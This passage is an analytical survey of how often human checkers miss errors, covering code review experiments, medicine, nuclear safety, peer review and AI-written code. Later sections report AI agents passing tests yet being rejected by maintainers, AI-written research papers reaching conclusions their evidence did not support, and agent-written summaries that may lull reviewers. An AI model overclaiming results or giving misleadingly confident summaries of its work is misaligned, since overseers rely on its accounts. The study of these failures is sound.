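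The results also bear on whether reviewers miss the same faults. About five teams read each module from different perspectives. Together, the teams using this method found every defect in three of the six modules and missed one in each of the other three, or 3 of 65 defects overall. If each team had independently missed 30% of the defects, all five would have missed a given defect only about once in 400 cases, and the expected number missed by every team would have been well under one. Three defects are limited evidence, but they fit the prediction that some faults are hard for almost everyone to find.

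### Adding reviewers on a live project

The experiments described so far used prepared material, but Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale*, studied review on a real project at Lucent Technologies, where a team was writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months they followed 88 inspections of new code, in units averaging about 300 lines. Eleven developers did most of the reviewing. All had worked at the organisation for at least five years, but few had much experience with C++, the language the project used.

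For each unit, the researchers randomly chose how many people would review it (one, two or four) and who they would be. They also chose whether one team or two would inspect the unit and, if two, whether the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. Reviewers prepared alone, with no checklist, and then met. The researchers set no limit on preparation, but the organisation's reviewers normally covered at most 300 lines in at most two hours.

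Two reviewers found as many defects as four, but one reviewer found fewer. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs, or two reviewers into separate sessions, did no better than keeping them together in one session. Fixing defects between sessions gave no reliable gain and sometimes caused long delays.

This experiment can't give a detection rate, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The researchers compared defects found per thousand lines instead, and the median was 12. They had considered estimating the total by capture-recapture but decided it was unsuitable, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects.

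The lack of overlap is a hint that each reviewer found only a small part of the defects. Suppose a unit contains 20 defects that are equally easy to find, and two reviewers each find three of them at random. About 60% of the time, their lists will have nothing in common. If each found ten, they would share about five. The lack of overlap could also mean that reviewers were looking for different things, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

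Either way, four reviewers with different lists should have found more defects than two reviewers, but they did not. Porter and colleagues looked for the reason in the meetings, where larger teams did not find more new defects and discarded a larger share of the issues that members had raised beforehand. Some of the discarded issues may have been real defects. If so, the additional reviewers did notice more defects, but their teams discarded some of them.

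Reviewers found 30% of all the recorded defects during the meetings. But Laitenberger and colleagues saw very little gain from meetings at Bosch, and Votta's earlier study of 50 design inspections put the gain at about 5%. Porter and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear how much modern review loses by doing without meetings.

Their records also show that only 13% of the issues individuals noted while preparing were defects that would affect how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style and ease of maintenance. The number of review comments is therefore a poor guide to how many defects a reviewer has found.

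The finding that one reviewer does worse matters because one reviewer is now the usual number, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers stopped using single reviewers in single sessions after seven inspections, because inspections done this way found the fewest defects and they did not want to endanger the project. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997) reanalysed all 88 inspections, this time allowing for differences in the code and the reviewers. It found no significant effect from the number of reviewers on a team, the number of sessions or the repairs between sessions.

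Four other factors did matter: the length of the code, its function within the compiler, and the presence of either of two particular reviewers among the eleven. A model with these factors explained about half of the variation in the number of defects found. The effects of length and function are hard to interpret, because longer or more difficult code probably contains more defects, so reviewers could find more without detecting a larger share. The code's function was also hard to separate from its author, since developers specialised in different parts of the compiler.

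The effect of individual reviewers is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned them at random. Having one of those two people on the team made a clear difference, while increasing the team from two reviewers to four did not. The result comes from one project and a small group, but it agrees with the wide differences between people that Hetzel and Myers found. An organisation that requires one approval therefore accepts the miss rate of whichever engineer is assigned.

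### Security flaws that nobody mentions

Participants in most of these experiments knew that their task was to find faults. Someone reviewing an ordinary pull request may be thinking mainly about whether the new feature works, and a feature can work well for its users and still have a security flaw.

Reviewers can miss vulnerabilities even when explicitly asked to look for them. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more genuine vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the reviewers differed in how readily they reported problems as well as in skill. The reviewer with the longest list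 of findings may therefore not be the most skilled.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether developers notice this flaw before and after a warning. A program with the flaw accepts outside data without checking that it is safe. In a well-known form, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name, and the program carries it out. The flaw is common and usually easy to fix. The experiment ran online with 146 participants, of whom 105 reported at least three years of professional experience.

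The participants first reviewed the code without any mention of a vulnerability. Those who missed it then received a warning that one existed. Many found it at that point, but 60 people, or 41% of all participants, still did not. The other 59% found it either before or after the warning, so fewer than 59% found it unprompted. Participants did better when the code made a possible attack visible.

These two groups of failures need different remedies. The people who found the flaw only after the warning knew how to recognise it but had not been looking for it. Those who still missed it may not have known what it looks like, so telling them to take more care would probably not have helped.

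In *Less Is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether instructions given before a review help reviewers find vulnerabilities. They analysed 150 participants, 71% of whom had three or more years of professional experience. Some received no special instruction, some were told to focus on security, and some were also given a security checklist. The researchers report that the instruction alone made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the code change and its vulnerabilities.

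The size of this effect depends on whether "eight times" is a ratio of probabilities or of odds. If it is a ratio of probabilities, at most one reviewer in eight found a flaw without the instruction, since the higher rate cannot exceed 100%. If it is a ratio of odds, which many statistical models produce, reviewers who find a flaw 20% of the time without the instruction would find it 67% of the time with it. On either reading, one sentence of instruction had a larger effect than anything Porter and colleagues varied.

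The checklist's disappointing result is consistent with those from Bosch, where a list of questions was the weaker of the two methods. Many defects can be found only by working through the code. Writing test cases or describing what a function does requires this, but a reviewer can answer a checklist question at a glance.

A reviewer's miss rate is also less simple than the formula suggests, because a short instruction can change it. The same person can miss a large share of security flaws in one review and a much smaller share in the next, after a colleague has asked for a security review. An instruction to look for one kind of fault could also draw attention away from others. These experiments measured the improvement in finding vulnerabilities, but not whether reviewers missed more faults of other kinds.

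### AI patches and the consistency of maintainers

The most useful recent experiment on AI-written code tested whether the people who maintain open-source projects would merge fixes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and uses the tests to decide whether their fixes work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by AI agents.

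The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes. If they wanted changes, they gave the main reason: the patch did not do its job, broke other code, or was too low in quality. METR concluded that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

That adjustment came from 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these and rejected the rest, about 15 patches.

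The maintainers accepted 68% of the human work that had already passed review, so METR used that rate as a ceiling and divided each AI system's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a system's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Without this adjustment, a reader might blame the AI system for all of the rejections.

The 32% shows that two competent reviews of the same change, at different times, often reach different verdicts. It can't simply be read as a false alarm rate, because some of the merged patches may have had real defects that the first reviewers missed. Project standards may also have risen since the patches were merged, and a maintainer who looks at a patch later may lack the discussion that persuaded colleagues to accept it. A maintainer may also reasonably request changes to improve quality without having found a defect.

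Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers' inconsistency affects AI and human patches equally. If AI patches include more borderline cases, or look unfamiliar in ways that make maintainers hesitate, the correction will be too small. The correction accounts only for good patches that maintainers reject. It doesn't account for faulty patches that they accept, and judging by the older experiments, there could be many of those.

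The study measures how often maintainers object to patches, not how many defects they miss, so it does not show that the patches they would have merged were sound. It does give good reason not to treat passing tests as equivalent to passing review. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about current agents. The evidence about maintainers' consistency is less likely to go out of date.

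### Detection rates side by side

Some of the results below are counts of individual defects, one is a count of people who found a particular flaw, and two don't include a detection rate.

| Study | Reviewers and material | What counted as the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | 59 programmers, 27 of them in review teams of three; 63 statements | 15 known faults | About a third found, averaged over reviewing and testing |
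| Basili and Selby | 32 professionals; programs of 147 to 365 lines | 6 to 12 known faults in each | About half found, averaged over reading and testing; reading did best |
| Laitenberger and colleagues | 60 professionals, scored in pairs; modules of 375 to 915 lines | 8 to 16 defects in each, mainly seeded | 58% to 78% found by each pair on average |
| Porter and colleagues | 88 inspections on a live project | No reference standard for missed defects | Median of 12 defects found per thousand lines |
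| Edmundson and colleagues | 30 hired developers; a small web application | 7 known vulnerabilities | Nobody found all seven |
| Braz and colleagues (2021) | 146 participants online | A known vulnerability | 59% found it, some only after a warning |
| Braz and colleagues (2022) | 150 participants online | Known vulnerabilities | Detection eight times as likely with an instruction to focus on security |
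| METR | 4 maintainers; 47 human patches | The projects' earlier decisions to merge | 32% of merged patches rejected |

The 40% miss rate in the earlier examples seems too low for a single reviewer. With a miss rate of 50%, a base rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%, an approved change has a 12% chance of being faulty, instead of 10%. If the reviewer misses two thirds of defects, as Myers's participants did, the chance is about 16%. These calculations treat each faulty change as having one defect.

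These experiments probably overstate how well reviewers do at work. The programs are small enough for one person to understand in a sitting, whereas someone reviewing a diff at work may need to know how the change affects thousands of lines outside it. Reviewers in the experiments usually have a specification that says exactly what the code should do, but few teams write one for a 24-line change. Participants also know that the experiment is about finding faults, and Braz and colleagues showed how much a reviewer's idea of the task can matter.

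The samples also contain unusually many faults. Myers's program had nearly one fault for every four statements, and the Bosch modules had between 14 and 29 for every thousand lines. At the density that Porter's reviewers found, a change of 24 lines would contain about 0.3 defects, so most such changes would contain none. A reviewer who has approved a dozen clean changes in a row has less reason to continue looking than one who keeps finding faults.

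Other features have the opposite effect. Participants in a laboratory know the code less well than its regular maintainers and suffer no consequences if they miss a defect. Basili and Selby's programs also had no comments. Using volunteers could skew the results either way, because people who volunteer for an online review experiment may be more interested in the subject than the average engineer, or may put in less effort than they would for an employer. Lott and Rombach advise researchers to use everyone on a course instead of asking for volunteers, as the Bosch experiment did.

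Experiments that use only code known to be faulty can't measure the false alarm rate for whole changes, which the formula requires, because they include no sound programs for a reviewer to reject by mistake. They can still measure misses and count false reports within a faulty program. METR's 32% is the nearest figure here, subject to the reservations above. Raising the false alarm rate from 10% to 32%, with the miss rate still at 50%, increases the risk in an approved change from 12% to about 16%, because the reviewer approves fewer sound changes and the faulty ones make up a larger share of those approved.

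## How often people miss errors when they check other kinds of work

Code reviewers are not unusually careless. Studies in other fields have also measured the share of known errors that people miss, and it ranged from a fifth for simple spelling mistakes to three quarters for flaws in a medical paper.

### Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet resembles a program because its formulas calculate results from other cells. For *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 information systems students to find them. Working alone, with precautions against rushing, the students found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, which raised the figure to 83%.

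The groups found only errors that their members had already found, and one group lost an error that a member had spotted earlier. If three people each missed 37% of the errors independently, all three would miss about 5%. The groups missed 17%, as one would expect if some errors are hard for everybody. A later experiment, *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), had no group meetings. The researchers combined the individual results into every possible group of three, and these groups found an average of 81% of the errors.

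*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), a review of the field, reports that people checking spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Some errors are much harder to find than others. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of the developers found the three hardest, and fewer than 60% found even the simplest. Experience may not help much. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, experienced inspectors worked faster than the others but found no more errors.

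People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them. Panko estimates that they make mistakes in 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a formula or a line of code. That sounds reassuring until the actions add up. If a final figure depends on 100 formulas, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the figure has a 63% chance of being wrong. A checker who finds and fixes 60% of the errors brings this down to 33%. (This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the result.)

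People miss errors even when proofreading for spelling, where there is little dispute about what counts as an error. Panko reports that they catch 81% of simple mistakes and 66% of more complex ones.

### Journal referees

Journals ask outside experts, called peer reviewers, to assess papers before publication. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Nobody mentioned more than five, and 16% mentioned none.

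The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither measure affected how many weaknesses the reviewers reported. One group didn't know it was taking part in a study, and performance didn't differ significantly between groups. This gives some reassurance about laboratory experiments on code, where participants may try harder because they know they're being studied.

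Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer was due to receive three test papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

These figures count only the errors that reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more, so reviewers may have noticed some of the errors they didn't report. A reviewer can also overlook six errors out of nine and still correctly reject the paper. But the reviewers who did not reject the papers were less observant. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the bias in how patients were assigned to treatments, compared with over 60% of those who rejected.

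Schroter and colleagues trained some reviewers between the papers they checked, giving one group a day of training and another a self-taught course. Both had only a slight effect. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, also concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. By contrast, telling reviewers to focus on security had a large effect in the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, possibly because those reviewers were told which kind of fault to look for just before they started.

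### The second checker in a nuclear plant

Many engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants take their estimate of how often a checker misses an error from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in final form in 1983. The handbook puts the chance of missing an error at 10% for someone who checks another person's routine work against written material, and at 20% for someone who checks it without written material. The chance is 50% for a second checker, and analysts may not assume that a third would catch any more errors.

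These tasks include confirming that a valve is in the right position, which is easier than deciding whether twenty lines of code do what they should, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to code review. The increase from 10% to 50% is more relevant, because Swain and Guttmann evidently expected the second check to be much less reliable than the first.

The handbook also has a general method for cases where one person's failure makes the next person's more likely. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence and starts with the chance that the second person would fail when acting independently. The equation for that level then gives the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed.

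| Dependence | Chance that the second person also fails | If N is 10% | If N is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 40% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 43% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 49% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the earlier example, the second code reviewer misses 70% of what the first one missed. The handbook calls this high dependence.

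Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgment for such figures. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park dispute how the dependence values were assigned in THERP, the handbook's method, and use experimental results to revise the equations. The table therefore shows what safety specialists were willing to assume and cannot confirm that 70% is right for code.

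### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, looked for evidence that this works better than a single check. They found 13 studies with relevant numbers and rated three of them as good. Two of those three compared error rates, and only one found a significant benefit. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

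The significant result came from a study that observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, where double-checked doses had 56% lower odds of an error. Nurses were not randomly assigned to double-check, so other differences between the doses may partly explain the lower odds.

The other good study was a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a mock patient. The researchers introduced a wrong dose and a wrong drug. For the wrong dose, 9% caught the error with a single check and 33% with a double check. For the wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%. These differences are large, but the sample was small and the result for the dose could have been due to chance. The groups also handled different drugs. The double-checking group gave insulin, which nurses may be warier of. Even if double-checking helps, two thirds of the double checks missed the wrong dose.

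In an older Australian trial of 129,234 doses, recorded errors were 2.98 per thousand with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. If the first nurse was equally careful in both cases, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors the first nurse left. That is close to the handbook's figure for high dependence, although the match may be a coincidence. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, and error rates fell on all the wards during the study.

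The benefit may be modest partly because many double checks are not independent. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer, whereas in a "primed" check, the first nurse gives the answer and the second confirms it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses on children's wards and found that primed checks were very common and no better than a single check. Code review is usually primed too, since the reviewer starts with the author's solution and description of the change.

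Nurses also skip checks. Koyama and colleagues report that nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of the required double checks for adult patients, depending on the study. In one children's hospital, only 30% of dose calculations were double-checked. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on such lapses, warns that a documented double check may not have been independent. Similarly, an approval recorded on a pull request may not reflect an independent review.

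People can also miss errors in the steps they do check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that the nurses could have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 of those cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, agrees that good studies are scarce but thinks hospitals should continue to use independent double checks selectively. This is reasonable because weak evidence of a benefit doesn't show that the checks have none. But recommending selective use doesn't imply that a dose is safe once two people have signed for it.

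### Three reasons why checkers miss more

People miss rare things more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner.

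In some of those misses, people saw the target but gave the wrong answer by accident. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Code reviewers also spend minutes on a change rather than a second or two on a picture, so the size of the effect may be quite different for them.

If the effect does apply to code, reviewers miss a larger share of faulty changes as authors improve. For the earlier reviewer, with a 40% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate, reducing the share of faulty changes from 20% to 2% would lower the risk that an approved change is faulty from 10% to 0.9%, if the miss rate stayed the same. If the reviewer grew complacent and missed 60%, the risk would fall only to 1.3%. Better authors would still make approved code safer, but review would contribute less to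 that safety.

People may also make less effort when they know that someone else is checking. Koyama and colleagues mention this "diffusion of responsibility" as a possible problem with double-checking medicines, though their evidence comes from qualitative studies. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested it in *Lean back or lean in?* by having 42 people inspect images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others saw boards that a robot had apparently inspected first, with its findings marked. People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2.

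Both groups looked over nearly the whole surface of the boards and said they had tried hard. The people who worked with the robot apparently looked at the defects without noticing them, so a log of review times or opened files would not reveal the problem. Since the other checker was a robot, the experiment does not show how large the effect would be with a human colleague.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and to check it less. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that announced when something needed attention. When the computer failed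 to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

The students had little at stake and no training as pilots, but the gauges in front of them showed the right answer. A reviewer with the whole diff on the screen may be in a similar position if an AI agent's summary says the change handles every case.

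### Is AI-written code harder to review?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code has to understand it first, because otherwise the change won't work. Someone who reviews an AI agent's change doesn't get this check on their understanding. If the automated tests pass, the reviewer can approve the change while wrongly believing that they understand it.

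He gives four reasons why this mistake is likely. The first is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill overestimate their own ability, so junior programmers may be most at risk. Second, people overestimate how well they can explain the way things work. Third, language models are fluent, so their code looks right even when it is wrong. The fourth reason is automation bias.

None of the four is based on a test with AI-written code. The original experiments on explanation used sewing machines, can openers and photocopiers, and the work on automation bias that Spinellis cites comes from other fields. He infers his point about fluency from how language models work. All of this is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether reviewers miss 5% more faults in AI-written code or twice as many.

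As with AI-written code, a reviewer can think they understand a colleague's change when they don't, but the colleague probably does understand it and can answer questions. Spinellis suggests that reviewers can catch most human mistakes by thinking differently from the author. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt this, since programmers working separately often had the same misconceptions.

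A direct test would give reviewers equally difficult changes with known faults, some written by people and some by AI agents, and would misinform half of the reviewers about who wrote each change. This would separate the effect of the code from the effect of believing that a machine wrote it. METR's study of maintainers did not count missed faults.

### Two research papers by AI agents

Experts can reject polished AI work when they know the subject well enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

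The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, one agent's paper received a 2 ("Reject") and the other's a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents had searched the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. The weaknesses were in their reasoning. One agent tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and concluded that the model's internal workings held no usable signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy." The other reviewer, David Africa, thought the results reflected choices made after the fact.

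These reviewers had spent months on the same question, which gave them a large advantage over the referees in the medical experiments. Kirgis and colleagues chose them for that reason. Ordinary conference review is inconsistent, and they cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions to accept or reject papers.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms. One, an assistant that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this reviewer had only bad papers to judge, so nobody can tell whether it recognised quality or rejected everything.

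The human verdicts have the same limitation and give neither a false alarm rate nor a miss rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

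Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often such agents fail. If agents produced an acceptable paper 70% of the time, two attempts would still both fail 9% of the time. A repeat of one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them, but the repeat did not add a new research question.

Two cases are enough to show that an AI agent can complete all the technical steps of a project and still reach a conclusion its evidence doesn't support, and that a reviewer who knows the question thoroughly can see this. Few engineers know a colleague's twenty-line change that well. A company that wanted every AI-written change reviewed to this standard would have to pay people to redo much of the work.

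## What the records of software teams show about human review

A software team's tools record every review comment, approval and later repair. These records cover real changes made under real deadlines, and far more reviews than researchers could pay for in any experiment. They show what reviewers do, but are much weaker evidence of how many defects reviewers miss, because the team itself doesn't know which ones were missed.

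### What reviewers write about

In their 2015 paper "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs", Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. That is close to the 13% of issues that Porter and colleagues classed as real functional defects at Lucent.

Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post about the paper, correctly objects that 15% is a share of comments, not a detection rate. The figure depends partly on how many comments reviewers make about things other than defects. Suppose a reviewer reads code with four defects, reports three of them and adds 17 comments on names, layout and structure. Three of the 20 comments, or 15%, concern defects, and the detection rate is 75%. If the code had contained 30 defects, the same 20 comments would still give 15%, but the detection rate would be 10%.

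The post then overstates the case for review. It claims that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half would include a comment about a defect. With exactly four comments each, and defect comments distributed at random, the share would be 48%, and it would be lower if defect comments tend to cluster. The post also cites a 2003 book for the claim that review finds an additional 60% of defects. Calculating that percentage requires a count of all the defects, and the post doesn't explain where the count came from.

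In the Microsoft paper, which Entropic Thoughts quotes, programmers judged only 33% of the comments on their code useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code base. By a reviewer's third review of the same part, the share was about 67%. Useful comments need not be about defects, but the result suggests that people learn a program partly by reviewing it. A team that stops reading some of its code may therefore have worse reviewers for that code later.

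### Long changes and fast reading

Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco Systems reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it entered the code base. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines of code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results, which come from Smart Bear Software, the vendor of the review tool Cisco used.

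Reviewers logged far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines, and fewer when they read quickly. Smart Bear recommends reviewing at most 200 lines at once, with an absolute limit of 400, and reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all."

Smart Bear uses the number of defects found per thousand lines to measure how effective the reviewer was. That number is the product of the defects present per thousand lines and the reviewer's detection rate, and the tool recorded only the product. If large changes contain fewer defects per line, the number falls even when reviewers stay equally alert. This may have happened at Cisco, where the 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each and over three times the recommended maximum. Some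 of the changes must therefore have been enormous, and such changes may consist largely of copied, moved or machine-generated code, which people skim because little in it is new. The same doubt applies to reading speed, because people read simple code faster, and simple code may contain fewer defects.

The advice is still sensible. It agrees with Fagan's slow pace of 150 lines an hour and with the search law, under which reviewers miss more when they spend less time per line. But it doesn't explain much about everyday review, where changes are usually well under the limit. The median change at Google modified 24 lines, and if reviewers miss half of the defects in changes that small, they must be missing them for some reason other than length.

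In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers beforehand. Reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to confirm what the author said and look no further, as nurses do in a primed double check. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and settled on the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and considered effects elsewhere in the program. Many reviewers were therefore still thinking, but they may have found a smaller share of the defects than they would have without notes. The same doubt applies to the summaries that AI agents write for their own changes.

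### Whether reviewed code turns out better

Researchers can also compare how much trouble later arose in parts of a program that received more review and parts that received less. McIntosh and colleagues did this in 2014 for three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They looked at coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed) and participation (how actively reviewers took part). *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of project records link participation in review to later software quality.

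A link between little review and many defects can arise even if review does nothing. A team rushing to finish a component may write it badly and also skip the reviews. Researchers can adjust for things the records contain, such as a component's size, but not for a deadline that nobody recorded.

The bias can also make review look less effective than it is, because sensible teams give their riskiest code the most review. Suppose 30% of the changes to a payment system are faulty and engineers review every change, while 5% of the changes to some help pages are faulty and nobody reviews them. If review removes 60% of the faulty changes, 12% of the payment changes still reach users with a fault, compared with 5% of the help-page changes. The reviewed code would have more than twice the fault rate of the unreviewed code, even though review stopped most of its faulty changes from reaching users.

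A correlation between review coverage and software quality is a reason to worry about unreviewed code, but it doesn't measure what share of defects reviewers miss.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full record of what happens to review when AI writes most of the code. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests they merged.

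At one company, the number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The study attributes only part of the increase to AI. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues in the same months, and its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

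The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include a written comment. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%.

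These percentages understate the change because the volume of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment from a human reviewer also rose, from about 39 to about 65, so the fall in coverage is not a sign that reviewers as a group had become lazy.

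A silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, since an engineer may read every line of a sound change and have nothing to say. But the median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. If changes of the same quality had received the same attention, we would expect both numbers to rise together. So either the changes had improved, or reviewers were examining them less closely.

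He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Since the mandate, the AI-authored ones had been about as likely to get a human review, and the fall in review coverage affected both kinds. The AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers evidently did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. The comparison relies on the company's own labels for AI authorship, which may be more common on certain kinds of change.

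### What a flat revert rate can show

The company's quality measures hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but according to a footnote it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that never merged rose by two thirds. Reviewers may have stopped more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more attempts because each one now took little effort.

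Reverts are more informative. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, whereas it should have risen if reviewers had begun to let through many more faulty changes.

A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 8% of merged changes are faulty, developers discover half of these during the study, and they revert one in five of those they discover. The revert rate is then 0.8%. If the faulty share doubled to 16%, the revert rate would still be 0.8% if developers discovered only a quarter of the faulty changes, or if they discovered half but reverted only one in ten of those, perhaps because an AI agent can write a repair in minutes.

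The number of bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level at the usage reached in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers call the link coarse because they lacked data on which files each fix touched.

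The share of AI-authored changes rose most steeply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so a fault in a calculation that runs once a year could easily have stayed hidden.

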